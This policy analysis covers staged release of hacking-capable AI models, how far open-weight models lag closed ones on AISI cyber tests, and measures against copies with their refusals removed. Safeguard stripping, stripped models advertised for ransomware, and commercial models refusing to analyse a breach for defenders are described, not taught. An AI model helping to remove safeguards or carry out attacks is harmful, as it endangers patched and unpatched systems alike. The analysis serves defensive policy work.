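Staged release can give defenders a few days to several months before a powerful model, or an open-weight equivalent, reaches everyone. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how quickly they can install fixes. On rough assumptions, a 90-day head start is long enough to install an existing patch about 63% of the time, and an 11-day head start about 16% of the time.

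### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published smaller versions first. By Commey's count, the largest version's weights came out 264 days after the announcement. Defenders had little to install in that time, because the main fear was fake text, which no patch prevents. The delay also didn't stop two students from building their own copy.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in important software before others could use the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. That was roughly ten times the number found with Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6.

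The programme's overall yield is harder to judge. Anthropic claimed more than 23,000 findings, but by mid-2026 Garrity could connect only 126 to published CVEs, and attackers are known to have used just one of those. Anthropic's public ledger of findings opened in May with 1,611 entries and had not grown by the time Garrity wrote, although more than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's policy. Garrity concludes that AI flaw-finding has been hyped more than the evidence supports.

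The number of CVEs probably understates the number of fixes. Mozilla alone fixed more than twice as many flaws as there are CVEs in Garrity's tally for the entire programme, so at least 145 of the Firefox fixes have no CVE of their own in it. A vendor may cover a group of related flaws with one CVE, fix a flaw before the faulty code ships, credit its own staff instead of Anthropic, or delay the CVE until the patch is ready. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each of these matters.

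Counting the confirmed flaws that people had patched on their machines before attackers got a comparable model would be more useful than counting the findings or the CVEs. The Firefox result comes closest to this count because browsers install most of their updates automatically.

### How long before an open-weight model catches up

Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos Preview, but it can't decide when another developer will publish the weights of a model that is equally good at hacking. The capability lag therefore limits how long a head start can last.

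AISI measures the lag by giving open-weight and closed models the same hacking tasks, finding the closed model with the most similar results, and counting the months between the two release dates. In its main test, each model gets five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which range from those suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience to those suited to a specialist with ten years of it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

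AISI also tests models on simulated attacks against whole networks. In one called The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. This comparison gives the upper end of AISI's range of four to seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and was not the best at hacking at the time, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than seven months.

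AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence. It has only a few of these simulations, and a model may stall either because it can't manage a step or because it can't keep a long plan going. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it measured.

AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably shrunk, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on only two models, which is too little data to estimate how fast the lag is shrinking. Commey notes that AISI has not published the 2025 results for each model.

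AISI warns against extrapolating from the GLM-5.2 result. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. That result doesn't predict whether or when open-weight models will make the same jump.

Later evidence suggests that they had not done so by the end of August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, whose weights were released on 25 August. Its score matched those of closed models from six to seven months earlier, in January or February, before the April jumps.

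The lag in general ability is shorter than the lag in hacking. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. The hacking figures, which suggest a little more time, are the better guide for planning defences against hacking.

### What Kimi K3 could do

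UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot still offered it only as a hosted service, and first published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights came out. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

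| The Last Ones | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Best closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The single complete attack matters because Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish this simulation, in April, and an open-weight model did so about three months later, though far less reliably. The lag to a first success was therefore shorter than AISI's range, although reaching similar reliability takes longer than three months. Attackers can often keep trying after they fail, so the first success may be the better warning. However, The Last Ones has no staff or software defending the network, and repeated failures on a real network would give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

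AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 the same way as GLM-5.2, but its blog listed no updated estimate of the lag by late October. Closed models have improved in the meantime. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke into a harder simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger security and no deliberately planted route in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. If closed models improve quickly, a six-month lag still gives defenders six months, but they have to prepare for a much more capable attacker in that time.

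### Why sharing the model may not help defenders

Landolt and colleagues built a mathematical game to test whether it is harmless to give a new model to attackers and defenders at the same time if it helps both. In the game, an AI developer chooses how many weeks to give the model only to the defender. The defender and an attacker then race over a small number of software flaws, each taking one action a week.

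The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The patch then takes nine weeks to reach every machine, based on the software industry's average repair time of 63 days. The attacker has to find the flaw, either independently or by studying the released patch, and write an exploit. The chance that each attempt at a step succeeds depends on which AI model that side has.

The probabilities are estimates, not direct measurements. The researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, gave it benchmark results, and averaged the answers. For Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of finding a flaw in a given week was 31%, and the chance of turning it into an exploit was 26%. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 22% and 14%.

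A step that has probability p of succeeding each week takes 1/p weeks on average, so the published estimates can be converted to average times. The table leaves out the attacker's option of working from the patch.

| Model each side has | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
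| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Sharing the better model makes both sides faster but doubles the attacker's lead, while giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead.

The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses barely changed. When the attacker had only Opus 4.6, the defender's losses were 28% lower than with shared access to Mythos Preview, and attack frequency was 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders gain from a gap in capability, not from a higher level shared by both sides.

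They attribute this to the defender having more steps to complete. That can't be the whole explanation, because by their estimates the defender would finish in about 35 weeks with GPT-4o, and the attacker in about 39. The attacker is faster with later models partly because the models' estimated skill at writing exploits grew faster than their skill at writing and testing patches. A future model that mainly improved patching could help defenders even if everyone had it.

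For the release of Mythos Preview, the best head start in the game is 12 weeks with one flaw at stake and 24 weeks with two. Because adding a single flaw doubles the answer, it can't be applied directly to software with thousands of flaws. The answer also depends on how much each week of delay costs the developer, for which the researchers had no data. The finding that a head start helps is more robust. When the researchers varied the probabilities at random, some head start was better than both immediate release and no release in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on which pair of models they compared.

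The game also assumes that the attacker has only the older model until the developer releases the new one. But the 168-day head start is about five and a half months, the midpoint of AISI's range for the open-weight lag, so an open-weight equivalent might well arrive before the head start ended.

### The chance that protection comes first

Commey allows for this by giving the attacker a chance to find a substitute at any time. The substitute could be an open-weight model, stolen weights or access bought through an intermediary. A defender-first window works, in this model, if the defender puts protection in place before the attacker finds a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. The chance of that is

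m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)w))

where m is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and w is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that the defender wins a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that somebody, attacker or defender, finishes before the window closes.

Commey's own values for m and s are illustrative, but rough ones can be taken from the records on patching and capability lag. Verizon's median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully gives m = ln 2 ÷ (43/365), or 5.88 a year. If attackers wait for an open-weight equivalent and the average wait is 5.5 months, s = 12 ÷ 5.5, or 2.18 a year. A 90-day window, the usual period that researchers give a software vendor before they publish a flaw, is 0.247 years. The chance of success is then

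5.88/8.07 × (1 − e^(−8.07 × 0.247)) = 0.73 × 0.86 = 0.63

No window can do better than 73%, however long it lasts, because in the other 27% of cases the attacker finds a substitute first.

The formula assumes that a substitute is equally likely to appear on any day, including the day after the window opens. This assumption fits theft or resold access, but not open-weight releases, because the lag was about four months or more in all of AISI's comparisons. The last column of the next table therefore assumes that the substitute arrives exactly 5.5 months after the window opens.

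| Length of window | Chance of success, substitute at any time | Chance of success, substitute after exactly 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 16% | 16% |
| 30 days | 35% | 38% |
| 90 days | 63% | 77% |
| 168 days | 71% | 93% |
| No limit | 73% | 93% |

The assumption matters a lot for longer windows but hardly affects short ones, which fail because defenders run out of time. A developer that worries mainly about open-weight competitors has reason to wait five months, while one that expects attackers to steal or buy access gains little by waiting more than three.

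### What the 63% leaves out

The calculation assumes that patches are ready when the 90 days begin. In Project Glasswing, defenders first had to find the flaws, and vendors then had to write and test patches. The success rates that Landolt and colleagues used imply that this work takes about ten weeks, even with Mythos Preview. If those ten weeks count toward the 90 days, only 20 days remain for installation, and the chance of success falls from 63% to about 17%.

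It also leaves out systems that nobody finishes patching. The 43-day median covers only the 26% of cases in which an organisation fixed a flaw on every affected machine. If the rest never reach that point, the 63% becomes 16%. That figure is somewhat too low, because the formula counts only complete fixes, and patching most of the machines still protects those machines.

Some software is updated much faster. In the 2009 browser study, 97% of Chrome users had a new version within 21 days. At that speed, m would be about 61 a year, and even an 11-day window would succeed 82% of the time once the patch existed. The same window would be far too short for network equipment that companies take months to update. No single window length suits both, so a developer choosing one needs to know which kind of software the model is best at attacking.

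The formula also describes one typical defender. A real window could fail because a selected organisation leaks the model or a patch doesn't work. The formula also counts the window as a failure if an organisation installs a patch a week after attackers get a substitute, but the patch could still help because attackers may not have reached that organisation during the week.

### Moonshot's 11 and 12 days

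Moonshot has released its two newest open-weight models in stages, first as a hosted service and then as weights.

| | Hosted service | Weights published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days |

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after the hosted model. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a Chinese news report, dates the hosted launch to 24 October and the weights to 5 November, in China time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* had promised the weights by 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) also dates the hosted release, and the gap is 12 days whether or not both dates are in China time.

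Under the example's formula, these gaps would have a 16% or 17% chance of protecting a defender who already had a patch. Even that is too high, because Moonshot reserved neither period for defenders. Anyone could pay to use the models from the first day, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block hacking. In Landolt and colleagues' game, this counts as immediate release to both sides, so defenders get no head start.

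The gaps still had some value. The Kimi K3 gap gave the two institutes time to publish their warning before anyone could download the model. Moonshot could also watch for misuse and close accounts during both gaps.

Many attackers would lack the hardware to use the weights straight away. 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far more than a home graphics card can hold. This may delay small-scale criminals for longer than Moonshot's 12-day wait did. It wouldn't delay a company that rents processors and sells access to a version with the safeguards removed, as one did within six days of GLM-5.3's release.

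Moonshot also removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the model, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33%. The filtering therefore took away less than a fifth of the improvement Moonshot had made in about three months, so it can't have bought much time on its own.

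### How much the best policy depends on assumptions

Delay has drawbacks, so a defender-first window may not be the best policy even if it is likely to give defenders a head start. Commey compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a defender-first window followed by release, immediate release of weights with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Commey's model adds up each policy's benefits and harms over time, including misuse by casual attackers, the work that wide access lets defenders do, and the permanent harm of being unable to recall the weights.

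With Commey's starting values, the defender-first window does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey says not to read this as a recommendation because it is so close to the model's two-year maximum.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not the probability that each policy is right.

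Commey's results depended heavily on the range of values allowed. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide, close to the 33.4% for immediate release with safeguards. The results also depended on the level of casual misuse and the benefits of wider access, which nobody has measured well. Within the original ranges, controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was low and in 38.2% when it was high. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of wider access grew.

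In 118 of the 642 combinations where the defender-first window was best, its margin was less than 0.01 on the model's scale, far below the typical margin of about 0.23. In one region of the model, the best window was either a few days or nearly two years, and in both cases it beat immediate release with safeguards by less than 0.01.

The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a release decision depends on than for making it. A developer that thinks casual misuse would do serious harm has a reason to delay or restrict access, even if sophisticated attackers can get substitutes quickly. A developer that thinks thousands of outside programmers would use the AI model to fix software has a reason to release it sooner.

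### Who has to wait

The main argument against delay is that it may hold back defenders more than attackers. A government agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal a model's weights, train its own model on the answers of a hosted one, or use a foreign release, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program often can't. In Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and ordinary defenders take 1.43, so withholding a model delays defenders about four and a half months longer than attackers.

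The argument depends on attackers finding substitutes for the model faster than defenders do. Commey gives an example in which attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. Releasing the model after a year would then add 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders, because most defenders would already have a substitute. Even if attackers are faster, release can still favour them if the model is much more useful for attacking than for defending.

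Open-weight models have helped some defenders, including Hugging Face after its break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

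Both points can be true, because a hospital and Hugging Face need different things. Most hospitals don't search for flaws in their own software but wait for the vendor's patch. A delay therefore does them little harm if the vendor has early access, and it may protect them while they install the patch. It does much more harm to a security team or volunteer maintainer who could have used the model but wasn't selected for early access. Landolt and colleagues' game can't show this harm because it has only one defender.

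A developer could reduce this drawback by giving more organisations early access, though each one added makes a leak more likely. The developer also has a commercial interest in how widely it shares the model. Commey points out that a company selling restricted access may prefer more restriction than is good for the public, while one that profits when many people build on its model may prefer less.

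Commey recommends ending a defender-first window when defenders reach milestones, such as tested patches and protection for important open-source components, instead of on a fixed date. The length of the window would depend heavily on the milestone. In Qualys's 2025 data, organisations had patched 65% of vulnerable copies four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, but took about nine months to reach 90%. If a developer waited for 90%, an open-weight competitor would probably catch up first.

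## What can be done after weights are public

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, but companies can make it harder to find and run copies with the safeguards removed, and defenders can protect the people and systems that attackers would target. A hosting site can delete a copy within a day, but only from its own servers. Protecting the targets usually takes much longer, but it helps no matter which copy an attacker has.

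### Removal by hosting sites

Hugging Face forbids content designed to damage systems, access them without permission, or generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to a third-party copy of the rules in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove the content or suspend the account. It also lists milder steps for a high-risk model, such as showing it less prominently, asking the uploader to make it private, or requiring users to meet some condition before downloading it (gating).

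A stripped model doesn't clearly break these rules, because removing refusals isn't the same as designing a model for attacks. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the AI news site Transformer.

In early October Hugging Face took down a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, though users had to accept conditions to download it. Other uploaders' models also stayed up despite being advertised for attacks, including one whose makers said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others.

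If the copy was removed because of how it was advertised, an uploader could avoid removal by rewriting the description. The removal may also have come late. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, so the copy could have been online for up to six weeks. A popular model with its safeguards removed can get thousands of downloads in two days.

Hugging Face acts much faster against ordinary malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories linked to a program that steals passwords and keys, the same day the uploader's first fake model appeared. That month it also disabled five models that hid a Windows trojan. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by then, and one copy was still available on another site, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows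 Trojan* (2026).

Malware is easier to police than models stripped of their safeguards. A scanner can find a program hidden in a model file, and the researcher who found the trojan had checked all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face. Identifying a stripped model requires reading its label or running it. But many uploaders label their models as stripped, so Hugging Face's main obstacle is deciding what to forbid.

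The best evidence on mass removal comes from image models. Civitai, a site for sharing them, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users then put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Civitai had announced the change in advance, which gave volunteers time to organise. They wrote software to upload models in batches, gave the models generic names and built a separate website for finding them.

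About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on one other site. The true share was probably higher, because volunteers were still uploading and some copies may have gone elsewhere. The volunteers may also have saved the most popular models first. Even so, someone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would no longer find the model. The largest language models may be harder to move between sites because their files are so big.

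### The accounts that make most copies

Three accounts published about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so a hosting site could affect many copies by acting against a few accounts. One of the three is no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs writes that copies of that account's models persist elsewhere, without saying how many. The other two accounts published 40% of the copies counted.

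Closing whole accounts would also remove a lot of harmless work. One of those two accounts has published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 are compressed copies of stripped models. Hugging Face could delete those 364 and leave the rest, or ask the largest accounts to turn down requests for stripped models. Either step might delay versions that run on a laptop, but perhaps not for long, because about a thousand other accounts have also published such copies.

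Software for running models at home may be a better place to act. In 10a Labs' data, 43% of the programs built on stripped models mention one popular tool that has its own library of models, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. If the company behind the tool dropped stripped models from its library, new users would notice at once, but people who had already installed one would keep it.

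### Companies that run models for others

Few people own enough hardware to run the largest models, so most people who want to use a stripped copy of one will have to rent access. The company that runs the model can keep logs, check who its customers are and cut off anyone who misuses it. Requiring companies to do this would therefore have the most effect on the most capable models, which also matter most. It would not have stopped the BOSSAI operator, who ran stripped models on local hardware.

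Some companies advertise models that don't refuse requests. 10a Labs describes a service that commissioned and paid for a new model from the maker of a popular family of models with safeguards removed. The service now charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its uncensored offering. Other people have since posted 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model. A law could require the service to monitor its customers, but it wouldn't affect those copies.

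There is no direct evidence on how well such duties work. When OpenAI retired two old models, three criminal services stopped working, which shows how quickly a provider can cut off access. The sellers could have avoided this by moving to another provider. A government would also need months or years to pass such a law and couldn't easily apply it to a company abroad.

Gomes expects restrictions to push people towards foreign providers and informal channels unless they have a supervised alternative. Gomes cites smugglers who moved at least $160 million worth of processors despite US export controls, and a survey in which 69% of 302 security leaders knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade bans, but not that bans have no effect, because nobody counted the people who complied. They are a better argument against an outright ban on models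 with their safeguards removed than against making hosts keep logs and check large customers.

Gomes would build some of the controls into processors, which could record large computing jobs or limit unapproved ones. Not all existing processors can do this, so the controls would take years to have much effect. Removing the safeguards from a small model also takes so little computing that a limit on large jobs wouldn't prevent it.

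### Licences and safer successors

A developer can forbid harmful uses in a model's licence. But common licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people modify a model freely, so removing its safeguards doesn't breach them. If someone breaches a stricter licence, the developer can send the hosting site a copyright notice. Under Hugging Face's rules, as copied by ConductAtlas, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action if the uploader contests the notice. That may mean suing someone who is anonymous. A licence is more useful against a company that sells a model with its safeguards removed under its own name.

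Releasing a safer model later helps only people who want to switch, though it could reach more of them if installation software made it the default. Hardening the new model before release might delay the removal of its safeguards, but so far such methods have kept refusals in place only a little longer.

### Protecting the targets

Defenders can raise the share of protected targets, D in the exposure formula for models, without reaching any copy of the weights.

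For hacking, raising D mostly means installing patches sooner. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 72% chance of producing at least one working exploit. But because the flaws were already known, a browser with the latest updates would usually be safe from these exploits.

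President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and distributing patches. The US Treasury runs it with CISA and the National Security Agency, and AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. The clearinghouse could get patches ready sooner, but organisations still have to install them, which many are slow to do. The order also requires CISA to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, but these bind only federal agencies and not hospitals or companies.

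For biological weapons, one possible checkpoint is the purchase of DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This works whether the buyer used a model with its safeguards removed, a closed model or a textbook. But a buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen, so nearly all companies have to take part. Screening also can't stop someone who doesn't need to order DNA.

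Fraud controls work in a similar way. A bank can hold a large payment to a new recipient for a few hours, and an employer can require staff to confirm unusual requests by calling a number they already have. Neither control requires detecting whether a voice or an email came from AI. Such controls can also push criminals towards other methods, as the shift from email to voice phishing suggests.

### Why friction can help even when people get round it

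Most of these measures only make misuse slower or less convenient, and a determined person can get past them. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed is different.

Casual users cause an unknown share of the harm done with models whose safeguards have been removed. If that share is 30%, a new obstacle that deters half of these users would reduce the harm by 15%, even if no serious criminal gives up. If it is 2%, the same obstacle would reduce the harm by only 1%.

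There is some indirect evidence that small obstacles matter. Many more accounts published models with their safeguards removed once an automated tool made removal easier, and developers tend to build on whatever model comes with their software. Adding obstacles should therefore put some people off. These would include people who mean no harm, and the account counts don't show what share they make up.

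Barriers to access are most useful when they inconvenience lawful users little. Requiring people to accept a form before they download a model whose safeguards have been removed is almost no inconvenience, but it probably deters very few people if anyone can accept the form. Checking identities would deter more people who intend misuse, but it would also deter some researchers whose country or job makes it hard to prove who they are.

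### The case against hosting restrictions

Security staff need models that will discuss attacks. After commercial models refused to analyse the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Boudier (2026) concluded in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that security teams should have an open model running on their own machines before they need it. A team that has to apply for access during a break-in might get it too late.

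This is a strong argument for open weights, but a weaker one for copies stripped of their safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) identifies the model staff used only as GLM 5.2, and nothing suggests that Hugging Face had altered it. Other defenders may need a stripped model if the original refuses their requests. Woodward accepts that such models help professionals who investigate flaws, according to 何's *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the Transformer article.

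The programmer behind the automated stripping tool says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the most common service among the web applications in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* was sexual role-play, which may be lawful but is hardly research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of stripped models don't justify the risk. Andrew Arditi, whose work led to refusal ablation, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" and that he wants researchers to look for ways of customising models without removing every safeguard.

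Sites that host models could decide what to remove as GitHub does. GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* allows material that can serve both research and attacks, and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. Under a similar rule, most models with their safeguards removed would stay up. But a hosting site could wait years for proof of widespread abuse, because abuse of a privately run model may leave no traces, whereas abuse of a program often leaves them on victims' machines.

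Open weights also matter to countries with little computing power. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud computing centres, only 30 of them with the processors needed for AI. A smaller open-weight model can run on an ordinary local server, so a government or university doesn't have to send its data abroad. Banning open weights would interfere with this use, but taking down copies with their safeguards removed from hosting sites wouldn't.

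The most defensible policy for a hosting site is probably to quickly and consistently remove models advertised for attacks, restrict access to other models whose safeguards have been removed, and give security researchers fast access to those. This would make the models harder for lawful users to get, but it would be easier to justify if sites published how often people downloaded such models before and after each change.

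### What the rules require

The June executive order told US agencies to design a framework by 1 August under which developers of the most advanced models would deal with the government before release. Participation is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order also disclaims any power to require a licence or permit to develop or distribute a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

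The government finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and wrote that it was unclear which models it covered. So outsiders can't tell how it applies to someone who plans to publish weights. For misuse after release, the order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Udinmwen (2026) reported in August, in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, that the US was considering a ban on open-weight AI.

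The EU's AI Act, which is binding, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

The Act does much less about stripped copies. Someone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes too little computing to qualify. Smaller models, which people strip most often, may also fall below the threshold for systemic risk. Other laws can still apply to a company that builds a product on a stripped model. For example, Gomes notes that the EU's revised product liability rules cover companies that deploy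 modified models.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* says exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect. The controls could therefore affect future releases of Chinese weights, but not the copies of GLM or Kimi that people already have.

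### How fast each measure would have to act

The deadlines in the table are rough and come from the best-documented cases. Where a measure needs a new law or new equipment, the third column gives its speed once the law or equipment is in place.

| Measure | When it would have to act | How fast it acts | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by a hosting site | Within about two days of posting, before thousands of downloads | Same day for some malware; up to six weeks for one GLM-5.3 copy | Copies on that site |
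| Limits on repackaging | Within about a day of the first stripped copy | Possibly a day, if the main accounts cooperate | Future versions for home computers |
| Duties on companies that run models | Within about six days of release, when paid access can begin | Probably hours or days, after months or years of lawmaking | Copies on those companies' machines |
| Licence terms | Within the same few days | Weeks or longer if the uploader objects | Mainly companies that can be identified |
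| Safer successor model | Before users settle on the old model | Months | People willing to switch |
| Faster patching | Before the first attack, often within days of disclosure | 65% of copies in four weeks; 97% of Chrome users in three | Systems that install the patch |
| DNA screening | Before the company ships the order | With each order | Customers of companies that screen |
| Fraud controls | Before the money leaves the account | Immediately | Customers and staff of organisations that use them |
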